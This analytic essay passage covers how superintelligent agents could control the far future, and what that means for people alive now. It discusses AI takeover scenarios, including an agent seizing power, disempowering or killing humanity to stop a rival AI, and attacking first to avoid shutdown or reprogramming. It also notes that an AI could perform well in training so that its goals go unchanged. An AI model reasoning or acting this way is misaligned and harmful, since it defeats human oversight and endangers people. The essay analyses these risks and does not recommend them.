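Most of this evidence suggests that intelligence helps players see when cooperation benefits them and stick to a plan once they have one. High scorers cooperated more than others in games that were likely to continue, but no longer did so when the games became shorter. Newer models cooperate more with generous partners and less in one-off dilemmas. The truck driver experiment is the best evidence that intelligence might also strengthen reciprocity for its own sake, but it was a single experiment with people who benefit from reciprocity in their daily lives.

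Whether a player cooperates can depend more on its goals than on its ability. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always, even though the game was repeated. Adding "Be a saint" made four of the five models tested cooperate unconditionally. An agent's designers could therefore make it cooperate even where cooperation doesn't benefit it, if they could give it lasting goals.

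Superintelligent agents of roughly equal power would probably find mutually beneficial agreements that humans would miss, and make fewer mistakes in keeping them. They would also notice sooner when an agreement had stopped being worth keeping, so an agreement meant to last thousands of years would have to continue to benefit all of them or be impossible to break.

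## How distance limits control

Agents that settled other stars would have to maintain their agreements, and keep their own copies loyal, across distances that make it slow to check on anyone. Nothing travels faster than light, so news from a settlement around another star would take years to reach Earth, and a correction would take years more to get back. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.25 light years away, so a question and its answer would take about 8.5 years. Across the full width of the Milky Way, roughly 100,000 light years, they would take roughly 200,000 years.

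A disturbance keeps growing during the delay. If it starts at size x and grows at rate λ, then by the time a correction arrives, after a delay τ, its size is

x e^(λτ)

Suppose one person in a million at a settlement holds a heresy, and the ratio of heretics to everyone else doubles every 10,000 years. At the nearest star, the heresy would hardly have grown before a reply came from Earth. On the far side of the galaxy, the ratio would have doubled 20 times by the time a reply arrived, and heretics would be about half the population. If Earth had to send ships at half the speed of light instead of a message, the delay would be 300,000 years, and all but one person in a thousand would be a heretic.

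More intelligence can't shorten the signal delay between Earth and a distant settlement, but an agent can avoid most of it by sending a copy of itself to govern the settlement. A signal crosses an Earth-sized planet in less than a tenth of a second, so the copy could respond to a heresy on the day it appeared. The founder's control would then depend on the goals and safeguards it gave the copy before departure. The founder could still correct faults from Earth if they grew slowly compared with the delay.

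### Six hours of sunlight

A civilisation could quickly send such copies very widely. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. Machines would first take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, so one square kilometre of collectors could grow into a swarm that used up the whole planet in about 31 years.

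The swarm would then power the launches. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could build copies of itself from local rock and send them on to the other stars in its galaxy. Most of the probe's weight would be fuel for slowing down, so the results depend on the type of rocket.

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached | Probes launched | Time to collect the energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
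| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

Nobody has built a machine like this. Armstrong and Sandberg based the 30-gram figure partly on acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can each grow into an oak. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes instead, collecting the energy for the fusion launch would take 11,400 years, which is still short by cosmic standards.

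Dust is a more serious difficulty, because at these speeds a speck can destroy a probe. For one probe to arrive, the number launched must be about

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous particles. For the fastest probes and the most distant galaxies, R is about 31. Ten times as much dust would raise it to the tenth power, or nearly a thousand trillion probes per galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest part of the design.

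If the design works, whoever chose the probes' programming could affect hundreds of millions of galaxies with a single decision. The founder could change its mind for a while, because light travels faster than the probes. A message sent a time T after launch catches a probe moving at a fraction v of light speed at

t = T / (1 − v)

after launch, ignoring the expansion of the universe. A recall sent one year late would reach the fusion probes five years after launch and the antimatter probes after a century. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, imagines probes that build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. But probes that obey later messages would also obey anyone who seized the transmitter, so a founder who feared being overthrown might prefer probes that ignored all messages, including its own.

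How long the founder can safely think before launching depends on whether it has rivals. Toby Ord calculates that a lone civilisation would lose only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies within reach by waiting a million years. With rivals, it could lose nearly everything by waiting. Armstrong and Sandberg describe civilisations that would all be content to leave the universe empty but launch anyway, because each fears that another will go first. A ruling group might also fill the universe with "police probes" just to stop dissidents from escaping.

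### Whether settlements would diverge

People usually imagine settlers spreading in short hops from star to star, with each colony founding the next. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an argument by Hanson that a species spreading this way would evolve to expand rapidly and use up resources without concern for the future. The colonies that expanded fastest would found the most new ones, so selection would favour fast expansion in every generation.

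Direct launches would give the founder's goal far fewer chances to change, since as few as two steps could separate the founder from its most distant settlement. If each founding of a colony preserves the original goal with probability 0.99, the goal has a 98 per cent chance of surviving two steps but only a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand.

Exact copies with error correction could do better still. Two settlements that had never exchanged a message could each restore the same original mind after a billion years, ask it the same question and get the same answer. This is a strong reply to the claim that settlements must diverge because they can't communicate. However, error correction doesn't prevent minds from drifting as they learn, and settlements that shared a flaw might stay alike forever while all departing from what the founder wanted.

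Even very reliable copies would sometimes fail. If each of 762 million settlements had a one in a million chance of abandoning the founder's goal, about 760 would abandon it. That would hardly matter to a founder who wanted most galaxies to be full of art, but one who wanted nobody anywhere to be tortured would probably fail, because a single settlement could defeat that aim. An agent can therefore have nearly complete control over what a typical galaxy contains and still be almost unable to prevent every exception.

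Some decisions may have to be made before settlers leave. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast said that humans will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, and suggested that we might want to settle before then what should be true for all our descendants. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count it as a lock-in event if independent groups send out waves of settlers and global coordination becomes permanently impossible.

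### The expanding universe

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the region this light can reach the affectable universe. Its edge is 16.5 billion light years away, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe. Most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond that edge, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

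An agent on Earth could receive reports from only half as far away as it could send probes. A probe that travels more than 8.25 billion light years can never send a report home, even at the speed of light. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so the agent could exchange messages with only about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies it could affect. It would never learn what effect it had on the rest. Slower probes could also settle less space. At a tenth of light speed, they would get a tenth as far and so reach only a thousandth of the affectable universe.

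The affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year. In about 150 billion years, even the nearest groups of galaxies will be out of reach, leaving our descendants only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies bound together by gravity that include our own. Before then, neighbouring groups could exchange hundreds of messages and replies, which might be enough to correct slow drift. Afterwards, no agent could control more than one group, although separated copies of an agent could keep pursuing the same goal.

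Ord's figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating. There is some evidence against the standard model of cosmology, and if the acceleration stopped, these limits might not apply.

### Running out of energy

An isolated agent would still have a very long time. New stars will form for another 1 to 100 trillion years, and the smallest will burn for trillions of years. A capable agent might continue long after the stars went out by dropping matter into black holes, which can release 5.7 per cent of the matter's mass as energy, compared with the less than 0.1 per cent that stars release as light. But the second law of thermodynamics implies that usable energy will eventually run out, however intelligent the agent is.

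The agent could get more computation from its energy by waiting. The least energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, and space is cooling as it expands. Ord calculates that 500 billion years from now a computer might perform a trillion times as much computation with the same energy, if hardware can work at such low temperatures. Other researchers have questioned the benefit of waiting. To benefit from waiting, an agent would have to guard its energy stores and keep its goal for hundreds of billions of years before doing most of what it wanted.

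### Meeting other civilisations

Alien civilisations might stop an agent's expansion much sooner. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand steadily, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations like ours from appearing there.

Hanson and colleagues assume that intelligent life requires several unlikely steps, such as the origin of complex cells. The chance that a planet has completed all n steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to succeed. Some stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so most intelligent life should appear far in the future, and humans seem surprisingly early. To explain this, Hanson and colleagues propose that grabby civilisations will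 soon fill the universe, so civilisations like ours can only appear early.

Hanson and colleagues infer that "grabby" alien civilisations, which keep expanding and visibly change the space they occupy, spread quickly, because we see none. Slow expanders would appear as huge shapes in the sky. Fast ones arrive soon after their own light, so there is little time to see them coming. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light and already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. They estimate that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the upper figure is well under 1 per cent of the affectable universe.

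These estimates assume that the evolution of intelligent life required unlikely steps. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no such steps, and that humans appeared late in Earth's history because the environment took billions of years to become suitable. Mills and colleagues say they haven't disproved the hard-steps model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends that model, partly because it offers a simple explanation for why we see no aliens.

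In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) leaves out the unlikely steps and calculates that probes travelling at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had launched them. Our existence in a region the probes haven't reached may not show that launches are rarer than this, because observers like us can arise only in such regions. As Kipping acknowledges, it may therefore tell us little about how much of the universe is full.

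We might also be failing to notice aliens. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without visible signs. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the signs were subtle, we could no longer use the empty sky to infer how fast civilisations expand.

The estimated meeting date is therefore a rough guess. But even if the meeting is only 200 million years away, aliens are a minor obstacle to an agent that wants to control the next million years, and a much greater one if it wants to control the next trillion.

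### If defenders have the advantage

Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about whether civilisations that meet will fight or agree on a border. If attackers had the advantage, one agent might eventually conquer the rest. MacAskill suggests that star systems might instead be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely.

Distance helps defenders in some ways. They have a whole star's energy, while an attacker has to bring its weapons or build them on arrival, and its information about the target is years out of date. But speed helps attackers. Light from the launch of an attack reaches a target at distance d (in light years) only

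d (1/v − 1)

years before the attack does. An attack from 4.2 light years away would give about a year's warning at 80 per cent of light speed and about two weeks at 99 per cent. Nobody knows which side would have the advantage, at least until the expansion of the universe put neighbouring groups of galaxies permanently beyond each other's reach.

If defenders have a lasting advantage and three powers have settled 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the stars, each could preserve its own values in its own region but could not impose them on the others. The way the stars were first divided would therefore matter a great deal. MacAskill notes that a rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. A single agent could control all the stars only if it, or copies that shared its goal, settled them all first.

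A defensive advantage would also protect settlements that had abandoned their founder's goal. In the earlier example, the 760 settlements that drifted couldn't conquer their neighbours, but the loyal ones couldn't retake them either. That would suit the founder who wanted most galaxies to be full of art. The founder who wanted to prevent torture everywhere would need reliable safeguards inside every settlement from the start, because no one could intervene later.

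## What each view implies for people alive now

Superintelligent agents would change the lives of people alive today long before a probe reached another galaxy. All three views of the long run allow for large benefits within a few decades. They differ on what reasons the agents would have to help or harm people, and on how long any help would last.

### If control reaches only the near future

Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest at tasks whose results someone can soon check. Much of what people need comes from such tasks. A vaccine trial takes a year or two, and it is easy to check whether a new power station produces electricity. An agent that could plan only ten years ahead could still make people far healthier and richer.

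It is tempting to conclude that such an agent would also be safer, because it would gain nothing by sacrificing living people for the sake of the far future. Suppose that harming people costs an agent h, perhaps because they would resist, and raises the probability of a distant outcome by Δp. If the agent values that outcome at V, the harm is worthwhile only when

Δp × V > h

If nobody can control the distant future, Δp is zero and this motive disappears. But even a tiny Δp could be enough to motivate the harm. An agent that valued the distant outcome a trillion times as much as h would cause the harm to raise that outcome's probability by one in a hundred billion.

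Most reasons for harming people don't involve the distant future. An agent that wants as much electricity as possible this year has a reason to take people's power stations this year. Impatience could make an agent more dangerous. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about how AI might treat humanity after taking over, suggests that an agent that discounts the future might immediately turn the Earth's surface into computers instead of preserving humans. A patient agent could build elsewhere first.

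An agent can also care about the distant future without being able to control it. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well in training, so that training won't change the goal. Developers who reward only short-term results could therefore still get an AI with long-term goals.

Such an agent may want power more when it can predict less. Suppose that ten futures are equally likely, and that a plan made for one of them is worth 100 if that future arrives and nothing otherwise. An agent that knows which future is coming should make the right plan and get 100. Without that knowledge, it can expect only 10 from any single plan, but 60 from building up money, computers and weapons that would be worth 60 in any of the ten futures. These reserves lose value over time, since rivals can take them or make them obsolete,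 but an agent that can't see far ahead still has good reason to hold them.

A superintelligent agent could seize power in months and affect people permanently, for example by killing everyone, even if it then failed to get the future it wanted.

### If lock-in is possible

An agent that could determine the long-run future would have far more to lose, so it would devote more resources to protecting its position. But it would also have so many resources that it could look after people with a tiny share of them. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an agent could leave people their sunlight and use all the rest.

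*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity would probably survive under a superintelligence that cared about it even slightly, because keeping people alive would take only a tiny share of its resources. The essay adds that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for people, and so no reason to exploit them the way farmers exploit animals. A commenter replied with an analogy from Yudkowsky, that someone with $200 billion doesn't give about $90 to everyone who would like it, even though that is a similarly tiny share of their wealth. Another commenter answered that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar share of a superintelligence's resources would be enough to keep humans alive. But an agent that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to give up even that small share.

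The agent would also stand to lose more by leaving people free than by leaving them sunlight, because free people might build a rival AI. If this gave the agent a one in a million chance of losing everything, the expected loss would be about 2,200 times the value of the sunlight. The agent would therefore have a strong reason to take away people's power, even if it was happy to let them live. It could do this by killing them, or by watching them and controlling their computers. An agent that cared slightly about people would probably choose the second, and people might then live long and comfortable lives with no say in how the world was run.

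People would be in the most danger before the agent was secure. The agent wouldn't yet have the Sun's energy to draw on, so feeding eight billion people would take a noticeable share of its resources, and those people might still be able to defeat it. Once it was secure, their treatment would depend on what it had locked in, and nobody could correct a mistake.

### If competition decides

Competing agents might also make people rich at first, by selling them better medicine and cheaper goods. Those gains could fade without anyone attacking. Suppose that people can initially afford a thousand times the land and energy they need to live. Their savings grow by 3 per cent a year, because they spend part of their income, while agents that reinvest everything push up the price of land and energy by 5 per cent a year. People will be unable to afford what they need after

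ln(1000) / ln(1.05/1.03) ≈ 360 years

This is long enough for everyone alive today, unless medicine greatly extends their lives. People who owned the land they lived on would also be safe from rising prices, for as long as somebody enforced their property rights.

### Trade between people and AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that under present law a company can switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals it dislikes, which gives the AI a reason to attack first and people a reason to attack before it does. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Small contracts might help, because a court could enforce them. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time.

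In one model, an agent that attacks while the other side is peaceful gets 5,000 and the game ends. Each enforceable trade gives both sides 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than 5,000, so both do better by continuing to trade.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but it could also make an agent prefer to attack. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, all future trades together are worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An agent that trades daily could discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but one that trades yearly would prefer to attack if it discounted the future by even 0.1 per cent a year.

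A more serious problem is that the attacker in the model earns nothing after it wins. A superintelligent agent could use what it had seized to earn more. If it earned as much this way as it would have from trade, it would be 5,000 better off by attacking, however many trades it gave up. Mutual suspicion could also cause a war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if one side expects an attack, it does best to attack too. If continued trade would be worth 6,000 in total, each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to attack.

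Trade also requires people to have something to sell. The usual argument that they will is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which the only cost is energy.

| | Energy to make a hamburger | Energy to make a cat video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
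| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, she gets two hamburgers for the energy she would have used to make one. The AI gets a video for the 10 joules it uses to make the hamburgers, instead of the 20 it would have used to make the video itself. If the AI became a thousand times more efficient at everything, both would still gain, but the AI would save only a hundredth of a joule.

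But the AI will never give more than four hamburgers for a video, because it can make a video itself with the energy it takes to make four hamburgers. If the person can make one video a day and needs five hamburgers a day, she will starve even though trade has made her better off. The AI could also gain much more by taking her energy than by trading with her. Trade saves it 10 joules, while taking her 10,000 joules would let it make 500 videos. As a commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, the theorem shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, not that it is better than killing the other party and taking what they own.

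Conquest is wasteful today partly because people produce most of the value in an economy. *AGI and war* argues that this waste would no longer deter conquest once machines did the work. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace, including an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither Israelis nor Palestinians could easily eliminate the other side and replace its workers with machines.

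Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They say that trade would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity using few resources and with almost no risk. It also would not restrain an AI whose scarcest resource was one that people need, such as energy, since the AI would do better to take the power supply and let people starve. If its scarcest resource was computer chips, it might pay people well to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to survive. Contract rights are therefore most promising for AI systems that would lose a lot in a war with humans, and look much weaker as protection against a superintelligent agent.

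### Wages and other income

Barnett examines how much people could earn in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Suppose that an economy produces

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

where L is labour, K is machinery and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, or aY/L. If AI can do any job, building more AI systems has the same effect as adding workers. Say that labour and machinery both increase a thousandfold, the amount of land stays the same, and c is 0.1. The wage is then multiplied by 1000^(−0.1), which cuts it in half unless technology improves enough to double output.

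Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to keep wages above subsistence for many years. But it can't do so forever, since productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. When people were the only workers, wages couldn't stay below what a person needs to live, because workers would die and the resulting shortage would push wages back up. AI removes that floor if it can work on less energy than a person needs. Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

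Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. In his model, a worker eventually earns the value of the computing power needed to replace her, and the average wage ends up higher than before AGI. Labour's share of total income still falls towards zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that civilisation's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. On those figures, 8 billion people would together earn about one part in 10²⁶ of all income from their work.

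Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly about scarcity. In Restrepo's model, doubling the number of workers and computers doubles output, while in Barnett's, land or energy eventually limits output. Restrepo's assumption may be reasonable for a few decades, but Barnett's is more realistic for an economy that has filled the planet.

Low wages need not make people poor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. (Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in automation.) Someone with no savings would depend on a government or on charity. Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments might become less willing to support their citizens if they no longer needed their work.

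### Bostrom's calculation

If superintelligence might either save people's lives or kill them, people alive now have to ask how much risk is worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) answers by considering only their interests, not those of future generations. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

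He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. At that risk, about 0.07 per cent a year, the average person would live another 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

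This threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. Bostrom calculates the result if people gain only 20 years of life, and in other models he discounts future years of life by 3 per cent a year. The table applies that discount to the simple choice between launching now and never launching. It also shows the effect of adding a 1 per cent yearly risk of death after a successful launch, which competition between AI systems might cause.

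| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
| --- | --- |
| 1,400 more years | 97% |
| 1,400 more years, plus a 1% yearly risk of death | 57% |
| 1,400 more years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 60 more years | 33% |

The extra risk in the second row cuts life expectancy after the launch from 1,400 years to about 93. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on the world staying safe for over a thousand years. That is easier to believe if a stable institution protects people than if competition continues without limit.

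Waiting could make a launch safer, but some people would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, it is worth waiting another year roughly as long as the wait would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than

(yearly risk of dying while waiting) × (chance that a launch would succeed)

Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. When the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, another year would reduce it by about 1.9 percentage points. But people have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and a launch without the extra wait would have an 81 per cent chance of success, so waiting would lower their chance of living to see a successful launch by about 2 percentage points. They should launch at about this point. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it takes 9.4 years to fall this far, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.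 If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is only 3.9 years, and the risk at launch is about 3 per cent.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers will have the real system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, developers should base the length of the pause on the results. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

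In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström regards Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper complained that it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, yet people will quote it to support acceleration. Many people want to live longer, but they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the paper's standpoint overall, and that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

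This reply is fair, but it limits what the paper can show about policy. The calculation shows that delay has a downside that advocates of a very long pause should consider, but not that most people would accept a high risk of extinction, even for their own sake. As Bostrom notes, few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and the best delay in his models is somewhat longer when he allows for this. The best launch date would also be earlier for old and sick people than for young and healthy ones, so no single date is best for everyone alive now.

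### Whether unpredictable effects cancel out

Someone who cares about future generations as much as the present one might still base their choice on the welfare of living people if nobody can tell how an action will affect the distant future. Philosophers call this uncertainty moral cluelessness.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, which seems obviously right. About a hundred generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that almost any decision about whom to kill or save, or whether to have a child, has enormous effects that nobody can foresee. The effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so he doubts we can judge actions by their overall consequences.

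A common reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Let f be the foreseeable benefit of an action and L its unforeseeable long-run effect. The expected benefit is f + E(L). If each good value of L is exactly as likely as the equally bad one, then E(L) = 0 and only f matters. The action could still turn out terribly. If f is 1 and L is equally likely to be plus or minus a million, the chance of that is 50 per cent. But the person choosing has no reason to expect that doing the opposite would turn out better.

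In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defends this reply for some decisions. Helping an old lady across the road may delay a driver and so change which children he later has. One of them might become a tyrant, but a tyrant is just as likely to be born if nobody helps her. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks we can ignore such effects.

She thinks other decisions involve complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons to expect long-run effects in both directions but don't know how to weigh them. For instance, giving money to prevent malaria saves children, but it may also change population size, which could be good or bad for later generations. We can't assume that these effects are equally likely to be good or bad, and even a small imbalance would matter. In the earlier example, if L has a 50.0001 per cent chance of being good and a 49.9999 per cent chance of being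 bad, then E(L) is 2, twice the foreseeable benefit.

The case for deciding by present welfare is therefore strongest if the distant future depends only on chaotic details. It is also strong if competition will lead to the same future whatever anyone does, because L is then zero. If lock-in is possible, launching a superintelligence is a clear example of complex cluelessness, since who launches it and what goals it has could affect the long run in partly foreseeable ways. People then can't choose a launch date just by comparing life expectancies.

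These arguments apply to someone who already wants to make lives better but doesn't know how. They wouldn't make a superintelligent agent kinder. An agent that wanted only to produce cat videos might be just as clueless about the distant future, and it would respond by producing as many as it could now.
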